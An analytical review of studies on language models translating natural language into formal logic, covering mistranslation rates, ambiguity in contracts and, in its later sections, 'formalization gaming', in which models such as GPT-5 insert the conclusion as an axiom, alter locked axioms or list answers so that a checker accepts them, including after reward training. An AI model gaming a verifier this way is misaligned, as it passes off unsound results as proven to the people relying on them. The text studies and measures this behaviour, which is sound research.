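The law school puzzles in AR-LSAT give much worse results. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Translate*, ran Logic-LM on them with GPT-4o. Only 33.8% of the formalizations ran without an error, and 51.3% of those gave the right answer. Random guessing would get about one in five right.

The accuracy usually quoted for a system like Logic-LM includes answers that didn't come from executed programs. Logic-LM scored 42.4% overall, but only 17.3 points of that came from executed programs. The other 25.1 came from the chain-of-thought fallback, which was right on about 38% of the questions it handled. That is roughly what GPT-4o scored with chain-of-thought on the whole test (36.8%). More than half of Logic-LM's right answers therefore lacked the guarantee that the system was built to give.

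To see where the translations went wrong, Ryu and colleagues took the first problem from each group that shared a scenario and wrote reference formulas by hand. To score each formula's complexity, they rewrote it as clauses joined by "and", with each clause made up of simple statements joined by "or". The score is the sum of the number of clauses, the largest number of distinct terms in any clause, and the largest number of simple statements in any clause. For example, "every member who pays is insured" would score 5 because it has one clause, with one term (x) and three simple statements. A formula meaning that some child other than Juan has the same assignment as Juan scores 7.

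Logic-LM's translation accuracy fell steeply as the score rose. One sentence it mistranslated was "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." GPT-4o translated the first half correctly but turned "and on no other days" into a subformula that is always true, which had the same effect as leaving the words out.

The paper's own system, CLOVER, starts from the smallest part of the sentence that contains no complicated logic, adds the other parts back one at a time, and has the model translate each longer version. It repeats this for several ways of dividing the sentence, producing several candidate formulas. When two candidates differ, Z3 constructs a situation in which one is true and the other false, and the language model decides whether the original sentence would be true there. The share of formalizations that ran rose to 59.7%, and 78.3% of those gave the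 right answer. The model was still GPT-4o, so the mistranslation rate depends on the whole system, not just the model.

Ryu and colleagues also sorted the errors in the hand-annotated problems. Wrong logic and wrong syntax together made up 53.7% of Logic-LM's errors. The rest included mistakes in preparing the problem, tests that did not fit the question, and things Z3 could not express. The last kind is another exception to the lower bound. A sound solver can still be unable to represent a question, although Ryu and colleagues write that the solver causes no errors because it is sound.

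### Scoring sentences instead of answers

By 2024, two papers had reported very different figures for how well GPT-4 translates. The FOLIO paper put its accuracy at about 52% without worked examples and 62% with them. The MALLS paper, which introduced a dataset of English sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4 itself, reported a score of around 80%. Brunello and colleagues argue that neither paper's method measures translation well.

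FOLIO's method scores each problem as a whole. A model translates all the premises and the conclusion, and the translation counts as correct if the solver then returns the right label. Brunello and colleagues object that a problem with one bad sentence gets the same score as one where every sentence is bad. A FOLIO story has about five premises, so a model must translate about six sentences, including the conclusion. If it got each sentence right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right in 53% of problems (0.9⁶). That is close to the 52% reported for GPT-4, although real errors are not independent and some don't affect the label. The method also accepts wrong translations that happen to give the right label.

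MALLS compares each formula with a reference, but gives credit for partial agreement. Its "logical equivalence" score pairs up the predicates in the two formulas, treats each predicate as a switch that is either true or false, and counts how many combinations of settings give both formulas the same value. Brunello and colleagues apply it to "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference is:

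∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

A model might instead write:

∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

This is a reasonable translation that combines two predicates into one. The score pairs InEU with CountryInEU and leaves Country unmatched. The formulas then disagree on one of eight combinations, where something is in the EU but is not a country, so a correct translation gets 0.875. A formula that differs from the reference only in using ∃ instead of ∀ gets a perfect 1, because the score ignores quantifiers. MALLS also reports BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences designed for translation between human languages, which gives the pair of EU formulas only 0.18.

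Brunello and colleagues split translation into two jobs. The first is choosing the predicates and names and deciding what each one means, and the second is writing a formula with them. They test only the second. They give the model a sentence and a list of symbols with an explanation of each, then use Z3 to check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the reference. Because both formulas use the same symbols, the check gives a yes or no.

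They ran each prompt five times on two sets of sentences. One has 159 sentences from the Grade Grinder collection of students' logic exercises, which has never been public in this form, so models are unlikely to have memorized it. The other has 1,565 premises from FOLIO. The share of formulas equivalent to the reference was:

| Model | Logic exercises | FOLIO premises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
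| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |

On the same FOLIO formulas, 28% of Qwen3-8B's translations failed the equivalence test, although its MALLS score of 0.92 could suggest that only 8% were wrong. Some of those failures are due to errors in the dataset. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 premises that both OpenAI models failed on every run and found that 93 had a faulty reference, or about 6% of the whole set. The FOLIO failure rates therefore somewhat overstate how often the models mistranslate.

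Two further tests were meant to check whether the models understood the formulas or had only learned surface patterns. In the first, a model had to pick the correct formula from a list that also contained up to eight versions with a single change, such as ∧ replaced by ∨. o3-mini picked the right one for nearly all of the logic exercises and for 95% of the FOLIO premises. In the second, a model had to rank seven formulas by closeness to the sentence, with two equivalent formulas at the top and two forms of the outright negation at the bottom. o3-mini ranked them correctly for 89% of the exercises and GPT-4o-mini for 32%. Brunello and colleagues conclude that chat models genuinely understand the logic of single sentences. The evidence supports that for o3-mini but is weak for GPT-4o-mini, which wrote correct formulas far more often than it ranked them correctly.

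A deployed system would probably do worse than the models in the table, because it isn't given the right predicates and has to invent them and use them consistently across the whole text. GPT-4o failed to do this in the Eastern wild turkey example. On the other hand, Brunello and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and did not tune the prompts, so they regard their scores as lower bounds on what the models can do.

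### Rates and their denominators

The table collects the main results from these studies. In every row, the last column is what the percentage is a percentage of.

| Study | Model and task | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Codex, StrategyQA | 33.3% of chains not judged fully correct | Chains with a right answer |
| Lyu and colleagues | Codex, CLUTRR | 12.0% of chains not judged fully correct | Chains with a right answer |
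| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4, PrOntoQA, Pyke | 16.8% wrong answers | All questions (all ran) |
| McGinness and Baumgartner | GPT-4, PrOntoQA, logic program | 6.0% with errors | All questions |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, Prover9 | 0.7% ran with a wrong answer | All questions |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, Pyke | 14.4% ran with a wrong answer | All questions |
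| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o, FOLIO, Prover9 | 20.8% wrong answers | Formalizations that ran |
| Ryu and colleagues | GPT-4o, AR-LSAT, Logic-LM | 48.7% wrong answers | Formalizations that ran |
| Ryu and colleagues | GPT-4o, AR-LSAT, CLOVER | 21.7% wrong answers | Formalizations that ran |
| Brunello and colleagues | o3-mini, logic exercises | 6% not equivalent to the reference | Sentences, with predicates supplied |
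| Brunello and colleagues | o3-mini, FOLIO premises | 20% not equivalent to the reference | Sentences, with predicates supplied |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into a single mistranslation rate. Someone who has just received an answer from a system wants to know how often a formalization that ran is unfaithful, whether or not its answer is right, but no row gives that rate. The rows for formalizations that ran include only the unfaithful ones that led to a wrong answer, and the rows from Lyu and colleagues cover only right answers, for a much older model. Combining the two would require both kinds of data from one system on the same set of questions.

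The error rate depends heavily on the text being translated, even when the method and model stay the same. Using Logic-LM with GPT-4o, Ryu and colleagues found that 2.8% of the programs that ran gave wrong answers on ProofWriter, compared with 48.7% on AR-LSAT. ProofWriter consists of short rules in regular wording, while AR-LSAT has sentences like the one about the Sales division. Either rate is a poor guide to errors on contracts or medical guidelines, whose sentences may be harder in other ways.

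The rates also go out of date, sometimes even for the same model. Lam and colleagues reran an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 on ProofWriter and found that the share of programs that ran had dropped from 99% to 20%, because the model now kept leaving out a closing bracket. None of the models in the table dates from 2026. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but a lower rate of wrong answers would not by itself show how many right answers still come from mistranslations.

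## Does every sentence have one correct translation?

Measuring a mistranslation rate requires a correct translation to compare against. But some sentences have several correct translations, and others have a faithful translation that doesn't support the conclusion a reader would draw, because the reader supplies a fact the text leaves out. In both cases, careful people can disagree about whether a formalization is wrong.

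### Choices, readings and missing premises

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, give three translations of "Every student passed some exam":

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

None of the three formulas is a mistake, but they differ in what the rest of the text can add. With the second, for instance, no later sentence can specify which exam a student passed. A test of logical equivalence would still treat the three as different, which is a reason to give a model the predicates before testing it.

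Fixing the predicates doesn't remove ambiguity, where one sentence has several readings. The same English sentence can also mean that there is a single exam that all the students passed:

- ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

This formula is stronger than the first one, so choosing it by mistake can make unwarranted conclusions provable. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines the correct formalization of an ambiguous text as the one that captures the user's intended reading. No program can check this, because only the user knows that reading.

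A text is underspecified, rather than ambiguous, when it has one reading but lacks a premise that a reader would supply. For example, if a text says that A is a cube and asks whether A is a tetrahedron, the meaning is clear, but a solver returns "uncertain" unless somebody adds the axiom that no cube is a tetrahedron. The survey calls such axioms the background theory, and notes that a formula can be faithful relative to one theory and inadequate relative to another. The translator of an underspecified sentence therefore has to decide whether to add a formula, rather than choose between formulas as with an ambiguous one.

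Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a sentence is ambiguous or incomplete. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a programming task that requires dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether single-digit months and days are acceptable. This could be an ambiguity in "mm" or a missing rule about leading zeros. Either way, a formal specification has to accept or reject 3-7-2026.

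In law, such a choice can decide whether a company qualifies for a benefit. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examines a Korean provision that let certain firms keep their status as small or medium enterprises until 31 March 2018, even if they had outgrown new size limits. The provision can be read as giving firms that were still too large after that date a further three-year grace period, or as giving them none. Bae encoded the second reading and compared both with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. The two readings gave different results for 189 reports, and the disclosures matched the second reading in 130 of them. This is good evidence of how companies understood the provision, but, as Bae acknowledges, it doesn't settle what the law means.

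People who independently translate the same law into formal rules rarely produce the same rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that when three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, none of their rules matched exactly and only about 3% matched in meaning. Much of the difference may come from the choice of terms, since only about half of the terms matched even in meaning. Scoring a translator against any one coder's rules would therefore partly penalize it for choosing different terms.

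A program that picked out the sentences needing a human decision would help, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that no AI can do this for every mathematical statement. Its example defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The definition works only if such an n exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation of this kind. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a program that flags most of the ambiguous sentences in ordinary contracts.

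### Contracts under strict entailment

ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements, pairs contract text with hypotheses about what the contract provides. Its labels reflect how people interpret contracts. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled part of the dataset under a strict definition, in which a premise P entails a hypothesis H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable and contradicts it if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

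The guidelines told annotators to rely only on the premise and not to assume legal knowledge or common business practice. Under these rules, 71 labels moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 moved out of neutral, and two switched between entailment and contradiction. The paper's text says 400 examples were re-annotated, but the totals in its table add up to 500, so between 22% and 27% of the labels changed. The table implies that about a third of the original entailment labels changed.

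One of the paper's examples shows what was missing. The premise allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. One way to formalize the pair, with i for a piece of information and p for a purpose, is:

- P: ∀i ∀p (MayUse(i, p) → DisclosedFor(i, p))
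- H: ∀i ∀p (MayUse(i, p) → Stated(p))

Suppose one company gives another its customer list so that the other can value the business, and the agreement never mentions valuation. The recipient may use the list for valuation, which is the purpose of the disclosure, so P is true. But H is false, because the agreement doesn't state that purpose. P ∧ ¬H is therefore satisfiable. P and H can also be true together, for example if the agreement does mention valuation, so the label is neutral. To get from P to H, the solver needs a bridging assumption:

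- B: ∀i ∀p (DisclosedFor(i, p) → Stated(p))

Given B, every permitted use is for a purpose of disclosure, and every purpose of disclosure is in the agreement, so H follows. The clause itself doesn't state B, though a lawyer might take it for granted and it may well be true of the contract in question.

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the labels by chance. A logician settled the disagreements, most of which were between entailment and neutral. Even people trained in formal reasoning often disagreed about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

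The strict definition doesn't remove this problem, because the guidelines allow some assumptions. They count "the company must disclose" as entailing "the company may disclose", which requires the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This rule is sensible, but a solver with separate predicates for "must" and "may" would need it as an axiom. Other labels seem too strict. For example, Wang and colleagues hold that a premise covering all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed" doesn't entail that confidential information may include spoken information. That entailment seems to need only the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing something.

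### Why a higher score need not mean more faithful reasoning

Wang and colleagues then extended the dataset to 610 examples, partly by rewording hypotheses so that they no longer needed the missing assumption. Five models translated the contracts into first-order logic. In one condition, Z3 determined the label from the formulas. In another, the model was supposed to get the label by running the solver, but the researchers took whatever label it reported. A third condition gave the model only the English text and the annotation guidelines. The accuracies were:

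| Model | English text | Formulas, label from the model | Formulas, label from Z3 | No valid program for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. With every model, the labels from the model beat the labels from Z3 over the same formulas.

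Wang and colleagues don't take this as evidence of more faithful reasoning, because the models often reported a verdict different from the one the solver returned when run. The models also relied on assumptions not in the contract. Claude labelled neutral cases as entailments in 8.9% of the examples, against 3.9% for Z3. Even a correct answer reached this way lacks the solver's guarantee.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't explain why the models scored higher. The labels are strict, so a model that adds an unsupported assumption should lose marks. More likely, the models scored higher because they can sometimes give the right answer despite a faulty formalization. For example, a model can recognize that Return(x) in the premise and GiveBack(x) in the hypothesis mean the same thing, but Z3 can't.

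Part of the gap also comes from invalid programs. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the paper's figures are consistent only if an invalid program counts as a wrong answer. Among the valid programs, Z3's accuracy would be about 59%, 64% and 57%, which is much closer to the models' own scores. Claude had no invalid programs, but its figures are inconsistent. The paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with Z3 adds up to 12.0%, while an accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, accuracy with Z3 was 88%, higher than the roughly 80% implied by the breakdown of the model's own errors. The comparison between 74.5% and 83.0% is therefore less reliable than it looks.

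### Adding assumptions or refusing them

A translator who adds an assumption to bridge a gap like the one in the purpose clause risks conclusions that the text doesn't support, but leaving the assumption out can yield "neutral" where a lawyer would see an entailment.

Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, argue for adding commonsense rules that the text leaves unstated. In their example, a children's exercise explains that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether this is because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown", although most people would answer "no" because they know that white surfaces reflect light. The researchers' system, ARGOS, has a language model propose a rule that starts from facts the solver has already derived. The same model scores the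 rule for common sense and relevance. If both scores are high enough, the system adds the rule and tries again, either with the solver or by a vote among several chains of thought.

On CLUTRR's family-relationship puzzles, ARGOS with Llama 3 70B corrected 112 answers that an ordinary vote had got wrong and changed 35 right answers to wrong ones. The model's screening of proposed rules for common sense was weaker than this result suggests. People reviewed 50 of the rules and found that the model had judged 76% of them correctly.

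Every question in these tests has the answer "true" or "false", so the tests can't reveal the main danger of adding assumptions. A system that always finds enough assumptions to reach a verdict is never penalized for answering when it should have said "uncertain", and on contracts that error matters more than any other.

*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter system, which checks whether each formal constraint has a basis in the source text, flags those that don't, and can remove unsupported rules. This would keep B out of the purpose clause unless the agreement contained it. The 71 relabelled entailments illustrate the drawback, since a strict translation of each should yield "neutral" where ContractNLI's annotators saw an entailment.

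Wang and colleagues' experiment mixed the two policies. They prompted the translator to write out assumptions from the legal context as logical statements, but any conclusion that depended on those assumptions counted as an error under the labels. In one case, the premise was only that either party must return all materials on request, but the model's formalization added permissions and clauses about which duties survive the agreement. Some of the solver's unwarranted entailments may therefore come from translators following instructions.

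The ARGOS paper includes a short proof that, when a translation adds only assumptions everybody accepts, the choice of assumptions makes no difference, provided that all of common sense is consistent with the premises. If one set of common-sense facts proved the conclusion and another proved its negation, the two sets together would contradict the premises. This condition requires people not to hold conflicting beliefs. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) drops it. One example in the paper is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. Somebody who thinks guests always bring gifts will answer differently from somebody who thinks the host would have asked for them, and neither has made an error of logic.

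Their method, PACS, samples many sets of assumptions from a language model and returns the verdict that most of them support. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 88% on a version of FOLIO with missing premises, against 77% for an ordinary vote. However, the samples are a model's guesses about what people believe. A majority verdict also hides disagreement among the samples, and a contract doesn't necessarily mean what most people would assume.

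### Listing the assumptions for a person to decide

Wang and colleagues propose leaving the decision to a lawyer. The solver first works only from what the text supports. If it returns "neutral", the system looks for a minimal set of additional axioms that would change the verdict, and the lawyer accepts or rejects them. They describe this as future work and haven't tested it.

The purpose clause is a good case for the proposal. The lawyer would see one question, whether the agreement states every purpose for which the parties disclose information, and could answer it by reading the other clauses. The verdict would then be "entailed, given B". This is more useful than "neutral", and it is more honest than "entailed" alone because it shows that the result depends on B.

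But a minimal set of assumptions isn't always informative. The weakest assumption that gets from P to H is always P → H, which means only "if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis". A lawyer who accepts that has accepted the conclusion without learning what it depends on. A neutral verdict also allows for assumptions that would prove the opposite. If the system lists only the assumptions that lead to an entailment, it pushes the lawyer towards that answer.

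A more serious weakness is that the list appears only when the solver returns "neutral". Suppose the translator uses a single predicate, AgreedPurpose(p), for both the purpose of disclosure and the purposes stated in the agreement. The premise and the hypothesis then become the same formula, so the solver returns "entailment" and the lawyer never sees the assumption hidden in the choice of predicate. Wang and colleagues' pipeline could cause this, because one step tells the model to use the same predicates for expressions with the same meaning. To list assumptions properly, a system would also have to list these choices of predicate.

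The person reviewing the list can also be wrong. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a programming language for statutes, reports a small study in which lawyers were shown code with a planted bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them spotted the bug. Judging one assumption in plain English should be easier than reading a program after a two-hour course. Still, Wang and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 19% of their labels, mostly over whether the text supported the hypothesis without further assumptions. Two lawyers with the same list might well accept different items.

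## Do models alter the translation so that a proof succeeds?

A translator may also add an assumption because the proof needs it. In Logic-LM, a language model writes the formalization and a separate program searches for the proof. With Lean, one model can write both. The kernel checks the finished file but takes the axioms as given. When a proof fails, the model can look for a better one, or it can change the axioms until the existing proof is valid. Either way the file compiles, meaning Lean accepts its grammar and proofs.

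Changing the axioms takes very little work. If the insurance text never says that Ana pays, one extra line still lets a model prove that she is insured:

```
axiom h : Insured ana
theorem goal : Insured ana := h
```

### Gaming and ordinary error

Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming. They define it as an unfaithful formalization that lets a proof compile where a faithful one would not have. If F is a faithful set of axioms, A is the model's set and c is the conclusion, then the model has gamed the formalization when:

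- A proves c, but F does not.

Replacing c with something easier to prove also counts.

An error can count as gaming only if it adds provable conclusions or makes the goal easier to prove. Most of the errors in the insurance example are not gaming. A model that overlooks the premise "Ana pays" makes its proof fail. A model that adds Insured(ana) to a text that already implies it is unfaithful, but it could have proved the conclusion without the addition.

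The definition of gaming the formalization doesn't require intent. It includes a model that drops the payment condition by accident and then proves that Bo is insured. To tell a habit from an accident, an experimenter has to check whether such errors are more common when the proof would fail without them.

### Asking for a proof of the wrong answer

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps of deduction. They ran every condition three times. When a file failed to compile, the model received Lean's error messages and could revise the file.

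In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In the free condition, it also chose the answer. In the directed condition, it received each problem twice, once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false, and it could report failure. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and removed the worked example of reporting failure. The hint was modelled on a study by Bondarenko and colleagues, in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine sometimes hacked the game instead.

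The researchers looked for three warning signs: a compiled proof of an answer that contradicts the label, proofs of both the conclusion and its negation, and, in a separate two-stage design, axioms that changed between stages. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the flagged formalizations.

The test for proofs in both directions works because consistent axioms cannot prove both a conclusion c and its negation ¬c. If a model proves in one run that Ana is insured and in another that she isn't, then either the runs used different axioms or the axioms contradict each other. Kim and colleagues go too far in treating proofs of both as direct evidence of unfaithfulness, because a faithful formalization of a contradictory text also proves both.

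Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass files compiled. A file that lists axioms but proves nothing also compiles, so these rates include many "uncertain" answers. When the models gave a definite answer in the free condition, it matched the label 94–98% of the time.

They also mostly declined to prove the wrong side. On FOLIO, 72 of the 203 conclusions have the label "true", so a faithful model that was told to prove every conclusion true should report failure on 64.5% of them. GPT-5 did so on 65.7% in the directed condition and 61.7% in the nudged one. The next table gives the number of compiled proofs of a wrong answer on FOLIO, with the percentage of all attempts:

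| Condition | Attempts per model | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 609 | 21 (3.4%) | 20 (3.3%) |
| Directed | 1,218 | 40 (3.3%) | 38 (3.1%) |
| Nudged | 1,218 | 59 (4.8%) | 40 (3.3%) |
| Two-stage | 609 | 111 (18.2%) | 72 (11.8%) |

Telling the models which answer to prove made no difference. The nudge raised GPT-5's rate by almost half but barely changed DeepSeek-R1's. The judge found an unfaithful formalization in 17 of the 49 wrong answers it examined from the nudged condition, and in 12 of the 75 from the other two conditions. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cases were independent, but they probably include repeated runs of the same problems.

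On FOLIO, the models proved both sides of 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the condition. Eight problems were faulty, seven of them because their premises contradict each other. After the researchers removed these, only four double proofs remained, all from GPT-5 in the nudged condition, and the judge called every wrong-side proof among them unfaithful. On Multi-LogiEval, by the paper's count, only 27 of 60 wrong-side proofs rested on unfaithful formalizations, while the rest came from reversed goals and ambiguous questions.

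Kim and colleagues conclude that single-pass generation shows no systematic gaming. Their FOLIO results support this, though a mild hint seems to have produced a little gaming in GPT-5.

### Locked axioms

The two-stage design separates translation from proof. In the first stage, the model writes the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. In the second, it receives this file and the English text and replaces the placeholder with a proof. The prompt told the model not to change the axioms, but the model still could because it had to return the whole file. The researchers then used a program to compare the axioms in the two versions.

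GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, or about 12%. The researchers set aside two of these because they came from faulty problems, and the judge classified the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge, 13 added invented facts, and 12 made the axioms contradictory, so any conclusion could be proved. By contrast, the judge found the conclusion added as an axiom in only two of the wrong single-pass answers it examined.

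The added axioms seem to have been a fallback. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts in the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the runs without.

DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice but still proved 72 wrong answers on FOLIO. Unless FOLIO's labels are wrong, nearly all of those errors must be in the first translation, and comparing the stages can't reveal them.

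Case 177, the problem about Olympic medals, shows both patterns. The premise says where the United States won the most medals, and the conclusion names the event:

- Premise: WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo)
- Conclusion: WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics)

GPT-5's translation represents places and events separately. It has no rule linking a place to the events held there, so GPT-5 could not find a proof. GPT-5 then added the conclusion as an axiom, although adding the missing rule would have been a smaller step. The file compiled, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain" because it rejected its own axiom as illegitimate.

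DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, although its reasoning trace contained the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The comparison of axioms therefore flagged the model that gave a cautious answer and passed DeepSeek-R1, which had made the premise identical to the conclusion. The judge did not detect the change either.

Under the outcome-based definition, DeepSeek-R1 gamed this formalization. Whether it did so to rescue a proof is doubtful, because the first-stage prompt asked only for a translation and told it not to predict the answer. Most readers would also take the premise to be about the Games. (Even the missing rule is unsafe. Tokyo hosted the 1964 Olympics too, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States.)

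Case 41 is harder to excuse because it comes from the free single-pass condition, where DeepSeek-R1 could have answered "uncertain". The conclusion mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created, but the model unfaithfully translated it with the predicate Adores. Its trace shows that it had decided to read the phrase as designs that Max adores. The judge missed the swapped predicate. The trace then arrives at "uncertain", but the model's final answer was "true" and the label is "false".

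The increase in wrong answers from single-pass to two-stage runs does not show that separating the stages causes gaming, because other things changed too. The first stage fixed the goal before the answer was known, and the second stage could not return it for revision. On FOLIO, 131 of the 203 conclusions are labeled "false" or "uncertain", so a faithful translation of any of these has no proof as written. The only example in the second-stage prompt was a successful proof, whereas the free condition's prompt included an example of answering "uncertain". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have induced the unfaithfulness. The 107 additions do show how GPT-5 sometimes responds to a request for a proof that may not exist.

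### Wrong answers from "faithful" formalizations

The judge called the formalization faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong single-pass answers it examined, or 77%. This should be almost impossible, because Lean had accepted a proof in every case. If the formalization was faithful, the answer followed from the text and would have matched a correct label. In each of the 95, the label, the judge's verdict or the text must therefore be flawed, unless the model reported a different answer from the one it had proved. An incomplete solver can't explain these cases, because it causes missing proofs, not wrong ones.

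| Label | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 5 |
| False | 52 | 6 |
| Uncertain | 41 | 18 |

Some source texts are themselves faulty. In one FOLIO story, Hannah works in student jobs, people who do so need to earn money, and if Hannah needs to earn money, then she doesn't need to earn money. These statements contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from a faithful formalization. A question in Multi-LogiEval reads "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" Read as an "if … then" statement, it is true because the premises establish that the weather was sunny. The label is for the claim that both things happened, which is false because the premises imply that Alex didn't get sunburnt.

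Labels are harder to assess. One FOLIO text places Beijing in Northern China, and the question is whether Beijing is in Southern China. The label is "uncertain", but Kim and colleagues say it should be "false". Under the strict entailment that Wang and colleagues applied to contracts, "uncertain" would be correct unless the text also rules out a city being in both. A judge that assumes no city is in both will call a formalization faithful even when it contradicts a strict label, which could explain some of the 41 cases in the last row.

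The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found six errors that it had missed, along with some false alarms. The judge misses an error only when it returns a verdict of "faithful", so at least 12% of those verdicts in the sample were wrong. Its instructions may have contributed, because they define a mistranslation as an axiom that misrenders its source and leave errors in the goal to a catch-all category. Adores in Case 41 was an error in the goal. The 21 proofs of a reversed goal among the double proofs also had errors in the goal, and their axioms could have been faithful.

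The researchers don't explain why the judge's breakdown covers only 124 wrong definite answers when the paper's table contains 290 from single-pass runs. The breakdown covers 35 of the 52 free ones, 40 of the 104 directed ones and 49 of the 134 nudged ones. The researchers may have first removed the faulty problems and the double proofs. If they did, FOLIO's contradictory premises can't account for the 95, and the judge and the remaining labels are responsible for more of them.

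Kim and colleagues interpret the 77% as a sign that wrong answers rarely reflect unfaithfulness. The figure can't support that conclusion until someone reads the 95 formalizations, but it isn't evidence of gaming either.

### Training on the checker's verdict

Neither model in this experiment is recent, and some of the key subsamples are tiny, with 29 unfaithful wrong answers and four double proofs on FOLIO. The researchers also didn't test any pressure stronger than the nudge. A more worrying source of pressure is training that rewards a model whenever an automatic checker accepts its output.

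Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested the effect of such training on a related task. The model gets descriptions of trains and has to write a logical rule that identifies the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives the right label for each train. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains, as in eastbound(train0), eastbound(train1), which is much like adding the conclusion as an axiom. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same rule again, since a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

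Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 mini more than 80 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never took it. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with a checker. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with a checker took no shortcuts.

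Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the reward for passing diverged from the reward for a real rule around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The incentive can therefore produce the behaviour, at least in this domain.

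Something similar happens when the output is a translation. *FormaRL* (2025), a method for training translators without labelled data, rewards a formalization if it compiles and a model judges that it matches its source. When the researchers removed the second condition, the translator soon produced the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Provers that fill in part of the statement can take a subtler shortcut. Asked for all real x with x² = 4, a prover can answer {x | x² = 4}, which Lean accepts. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known problem in reinforcement learning and avoids it by allowing a prover to propose only numbers.

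*Re:Form* (2025) points the other way. It trained a model with rewards to write specifications in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and classified 115 failures. Only 4 were trivial specifications, while 60 were weaker than the reference. The paper takes this as a sign that cheating is rare. But a weaker specification is easier to satisfy, and if a program passes only because of that, it fits the outcome-based definition of gaming. (A prover can also exploit a bug in the checker. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a case involving Lean 4.9.0, but that kind of fault leaves the translation intact.)

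### Newer models and enforced locks

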